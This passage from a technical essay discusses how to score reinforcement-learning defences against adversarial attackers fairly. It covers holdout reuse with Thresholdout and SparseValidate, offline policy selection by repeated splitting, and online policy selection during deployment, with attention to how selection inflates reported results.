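- every candidate tried for each defence, including abandoned versions, with the number of training runs for each
- the selection score, the floor for return without attack, and when the developer fixed them
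- the training seeds and episode seeds for validation, for the final attacker search and for the final score
- the kinds of attacker in each stage, the settings searched, the number of attackers and how long each trained
- how many times the developer ran the final test, and what she changed between attempts
- the final score of every retrained agent, and whether the interval treats training runs or episodes as independent
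- the winner's validation score next to its final score

A reader can use this information to check the separation in a few minutes. She can compare the seed lists for overlap, multiply the number of candidates by the number of runs to see how much tuning each defence received, and recalculate the interval from the individual run scores. If the validation and final scores are identical, the developer has almost certainly published the score she used to choose the defence.

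The developer can record much of this in files. The advrl library of Andam and colleagues already saves the settings of the attacked agent and of each attack, along with the seeds and returns. Readers can't tell from these files whether she tried a candidate and left it off the list. If she publishes a dated plan before the final test, they can at least see which candidates, attackers and seeds she committed to, and ask about any that differ in the paper.

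## When may the same episodes serve more than one purpose?

A developer who follows the nine steps uses her test episodes once. But she may see a bad result, improve the defence and want to test again, or she may have too few episodes to set any aside. Some defences also keep learning from the episodes used to score them.

### A test the developer has already seen

A test result remains valid for the defence a researcher tested, even after she has seen the result. She needs a new test only if the result leads her to change the defence or choose another.

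With a simulator, the old test episodes can become validation episodes, and drawing new seeds for the next test takes almost no compute. Training new attackers takes far more, since a search with 400 attackers at two million steps each uses 800 million steps for every changed or retrained agent. Running the old attackers on new seeds is no substitute, because they trained against the old agent.

### The reusable holdout

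Sometimes nobody can collect new data, as with a finished medical trial. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method for answering many queries with one holdout set. The developer may use a training set freely, but she can access the holdout set only through a program. Each query assigns every data point a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a classifier labels the point correctly and 0 if not. She wants to know the query's average over the whole population the data came from.

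She first sets a threshold, an amount of noise, and a budget, which is the number of disagreements the program may reveal. For each query, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the averages differ by less than the threshold, which it blurs with random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
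3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04 and little noise, the method returns 0.72 for a classifier that scores 0.72 in training and 0.70 on the holdout set. For one that scores 0.80 and 0.70, it returns a value close to 0.70, and the budget falls by one.

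A developer can overfit the holdout set only by learning its quirks, and these answers reveal very little about them. The proof uses differential privacy, a condition from data protection. It requires that replacing any one data point changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e<sup>a</sup>, where a is a small number. If the developer's only access to the holdout set is through such answers, then for each query she devises

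$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{holdout average} - \text{true average}| > a\,\big] \;\le\; 6\,e^{-a^2 n}$$

where n is the number of holdout points. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, tested Thresholdout on artificial data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. They used 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 attributes, and kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. With 500 attributes, the classifier seemed to be over 63% accurate on both sets. Because they had used both sets to build the classifier, agreement between the two scores did not rule out overfitting. The overfitting disappeared when they consulted the holdout set only through Thresholdout.

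A developer with a simulator is usually better off running new episodes for each query than using this method. Suppose she has 100 queries and a budget of ten disagreements, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth. With the constants in the proof, she would need about 13.8 million holdout points, whereas 415 new episodes for each query, or 41,500 in total, would give the same guarantee. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and far fewer points sufficed in their experiment.

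If she can't run new episodes, SparseValidate, a simpler program by the same researchers, may suit her better. It answers only yes or no, and stops after a set number of yeses. She might ask whether an agent's training average is more than 0.1 above its holdout average. With 20 questions and a limit of two yeses, there are at most 211 possible histories of answers, so adapting to the answers can multiply the chance of an error by at most 211. For an agent chosen in advance, the chance that the average of 500 holdout points is more than 0.1 above the true average is below 0.00005. Multiplying that by 211 gives a chance of at most about 1%, even for an agent she designs after seeing 19 answers.

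### When the attacker adapts

To use Thresholdout on a defended agent, the developer could treat episode seeds as the data points. Each query would measure one agent's return against one attacker, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that she draws the seeds independently from one distribution and uses the holdout seeds only through Thresholdout. She can choose each query after seeing earlier answers, so she may bring a new attacker every time, provided that it was trained on seeds outside the holdout set. Training an attacker on the holdout seeds would bypass Thresholdout, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

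Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average return against the attacker in the query, which is an upper limit on the robust return. SparseValidate accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, including whether the lowest average return across several attackers falls below a floor, but the answer depends on the choice of attackers.

Treating the attackers as data points would be worse. The proof would then hold only if they were independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker trained against the finished defence comes from a distribution that depends on that defence. In Go, the original ring attack won no games against the version of KataGo trained to resist it, but a new attacker won 92%. Adding any amount of noise to the answers about the first attacker would not have helped the developer predict the second attacker's success.

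### Choosing from recorded episodes

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on episodes that another policy generated, such as records of a hospital's past treatment decisions. The developer has no simulator and can't safely try each candidate policy on patients, so she has to estimate how well it would do. One way is importance sampling, which, like Advis, gives more weight to the returns of episodes in which the candidate would probably have taken the same actions.

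The values an agent predicts during training are an unreliable basis for choosing a policy. Researchers trained a total of 36 policies on three sets of recorded Hopper episodes and, for each set, picked the policy with the highest predicted value. On one set, the chosen policy scored 2,381 in the simulator, close to the best policy's 2,470. On another, it scored 328, while the best policy scored 3,658.

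Splitting the episodes into a training half and a validation half gives a fairer comparison, but the result can depend on the split. Suppose that only three of 200 recorded episodes contain a sequence of actions that leads to a very high return. A good method can learn the sequence only if at least one of the three is in the training half, and its validation score will reflect this only if at least one is in the validation half. A random split puts all three in the same half about 25% of the time, and the developer then rejects the method.

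Repeated random splitting makes this less likely. The developer splits the episodes in half, trains every candidate on one half, and estimates its return on the other. She repeats this several times with new random splits, averages each candidate's estimates, chooses the candidate with the highest average, and retrains it on all the episodes. With five splits in the example above, at least three fairly reflect the good method's performance about 90% of the time.

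Researchers tried five splits on simulated sepsis treatment and checked each choice in the simulator. For two learning methods, the chosen settings were in about the top 6% of those tried, but for plain imitation of the recorded actions, the chosen setting was only slightly better than the median. The method of estimating returns mattered more. Three versions of importance sampling led to policies with true returns between 4.5 and 6.8, while seven of eight versions of a neural-network estimator led to returns below −14. That estimator assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, which is false in this simulation.

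The winning candidate's average is still too high to publish. Using more splits reduces the effect of chance in how the developer divides the episodes, but every split draws on the same episodes. If patients in the records happened to recover unusually often after one treatment, candidates that recommend it would score higher on all the splits.

Results from supervised learning show a similar pattern. Schneider and colleagues analysed searches of 500 settings each. For a linear classifier with 500 rows of data, using five random splits instead of one lowered the fitted gap between validation and test accuracy from 0.030 to 0.013. The accuracy lost by not choosing the best setting tried (the regret) fell from 0.011 to 0.005. Repeated splitting led to better choices, but the chosen setting's validation accuracy was still higher than its test accuracy.

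### The price of holding data back

To get a fair score, the developer has to set some episodes aside before the first split, but this can cause problems when few episodes are valuable. In the example with three valuable episodes, a test set of 40 would contain at least one of them about half the time. If it contained exactly one, a random split of the remaining 160 episodes would put the other two in the same half about 50% of the time, so single splits would fail twice as often. If it contained none, the test score would not reflect a good policy's ability to get the high return.

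According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque found in 2018 that holding back more data can lead to a worse choice. He tuned support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Picking the final setting on an extra selection set gave worse results on new data, because less data remained for tuning. Drawing new validation splits during the search helped.

However, Lévesque used the extra set to make the choice. His result is a reason not to split the selection data further, but it doesn't make the winner's validation score fair. A developer with few episodes could instead rotate the test set, leaving out a different fifth of the episodes each time, as in leave-one-out testing of environments. All the episodes can then be used in the final training.

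Attacks leave even fewer useful recorded episodes. When an attacker shows the agent a false state h(s) instead of the true state s, the agent acts in s as it would normally act in h(s), so it is in effect a different policy. In principle, the developer can therefore estimate the attacked agent's return from the same records. But an effective attack pushes the agent towards bad actions that a competent recording policy would rarely have taken, so a few episodes would carry most of the weight in the estimate. An attacker that searches for the lowest estimated return would also find errors in the estimate, not just real weaknesses in the agent. The sepsis experiments included no attacker, so they don't show how serious these problems are.

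### Choosing a policy during deployment

A defence can also choose among policies while the agent is in use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, train a small set of policies in advance and use the returns of deployment episodes to decide how often to run each one. They argue that a single policy prepared for the strongest attacker performs poorly when the attack is weak or absent. They add policies one at a time during training, each meant to beat all the earlier ones against at least one attacker.

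At the start of deployment, every policy has the same probability of use. The agent draws a policy for each episode, keeps it until the episode ends, and records the return R<sub>t</sub>. That policy receives a credit of R<sub>t</sub> divided by its probability, and the others receive zero. If C<sub>t</sub>(π) is the total credit of policy π after t episodes, its next probability is

$$p_{t+1}(\pi) = \frac{e^{\eta\, C_t(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{\eta\, C_t(\pi')}}$$

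where η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by the probability makes up for the episodes in which the agent didn't use a policy. A policy with a probability of 0.2 and a return of 3,000 gets 15,000 in one episode out of five, which averages 3,000.

Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, which here means the return lost over T episodes compared with the best single policy in the set:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ J(\pi, h_t) - J(\pi_t, h_t) \big]$$

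J is the expected return, h<sub>t</sub> is the attacker in episode t, and π<sub>t</sub> is the policy the agent used. With N policies and a largest possible return of H, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N \ln N}{T}}$$

This limit on regret holds for any sequence of attackers, but it is loose. For five policies, the limit is 80% of the largest possible return after 50 episodes and 20% after 800. Low regret also doesn't imply robustness, because if one attack breaks all five policies, the agent can fail in every episode and still have no regret.

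The experiments used five policies on four simulated robots. Liu and colleagues trained 108 attackers for each defence and reported results under the strongest of them, under random noise and under Robust SARSA. They also ran the same learning rule on a set of three earlier defences, SA-ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL, to see whether online learning alone explained the gains. The table gives the lowest average return under any of the attacks.

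| Robot | Five new policies | Three earlier defences as a set | WocaR-RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,526 | 2,442 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 5,803 | 3,158 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,411 | 4,328 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 4,312 | 3,246 | 3,164 |

The new policies also had the highest return without attack on all four robots. On Walker2d and Ant, their lead under attack is far too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. Most of it comes from the policies themselves, since the set of earlier defences did only slightly better than WocaR-RL alone. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the lead over WocaR-RL is about 1.4 standard errors, with 50 episodes per score.

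The size of the Walker2d lead is uncertain. A second table in the paper gives the new method's median as 4,239 under the same attack, not 5,803. That figure and its standard deviation are identical to those for the best WocaR-RL run, so it may be a copying error. The Ant row has the same problem. Even with a median of 4,239, the new method would lead by about 1,500 points.

### Which deployment episodes count?

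The agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy, but each published score is an average over 50 episodes. Liu and colleagues don't state whether those 50 episodes came after the learning. If they did, the scores measure an agent that has already identified its best policy against the attacker, and they exclude the returns it lost while learning.

Those losses can matter, especially in a short deployment. Suppose that one policy earns 4,300 against the attacker and the other four earn 3,000, and that the probability of choosing the best policy rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 over 800 episodes. The average return is then about 3,290 over the first 50 episodes, 3,780 over the first 800, and 4,260 over 10,000. A developer should therefore state how long the deployment lasts and count every episode in it.

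Counting every episode also avoids selection inflation, even though the same episodes guide the choice of policy. The agent draws each policy before it knows the episode's return, and nobody discards the bad returns afterwards. Suppose five policies all have a true return of 1,000, each plays ten episodes, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 600. The highest of the five averages is expected to be about 1,221, but the average over all 50 episodes is still expected to be 1,000. If the developer stops the learning and keeps only the leading policy, she needs new episodes to score it.

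She must also use other episodes to choose the policies, the learning speed η and the length of the deployment. If she tries ten values of η in the reported deployment and publishes the best total, that total will again be inflated. Liu and colleagues tested sets of three, five and seven policies. They used five in their main table although seven scored higher, so choosing the size of the set doesn't seem to have inflated their results.

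An attacker can also adapt during deployment. On Ant, Liu and colleagues switched the attack on and off, at regular intervals or at random, and their agent kept a higher average return than PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. But these attackers didn't respond to the agent. A more dangerous attacker might stay harmless until the agent almost always uses one policy, then attack that policy's weakness. To test for this, the developer would have to train attackers over whole deployments and repeat the deployment with new seeds. Each deployment would count as only one independent result, because its early episodes affect all the later ones.
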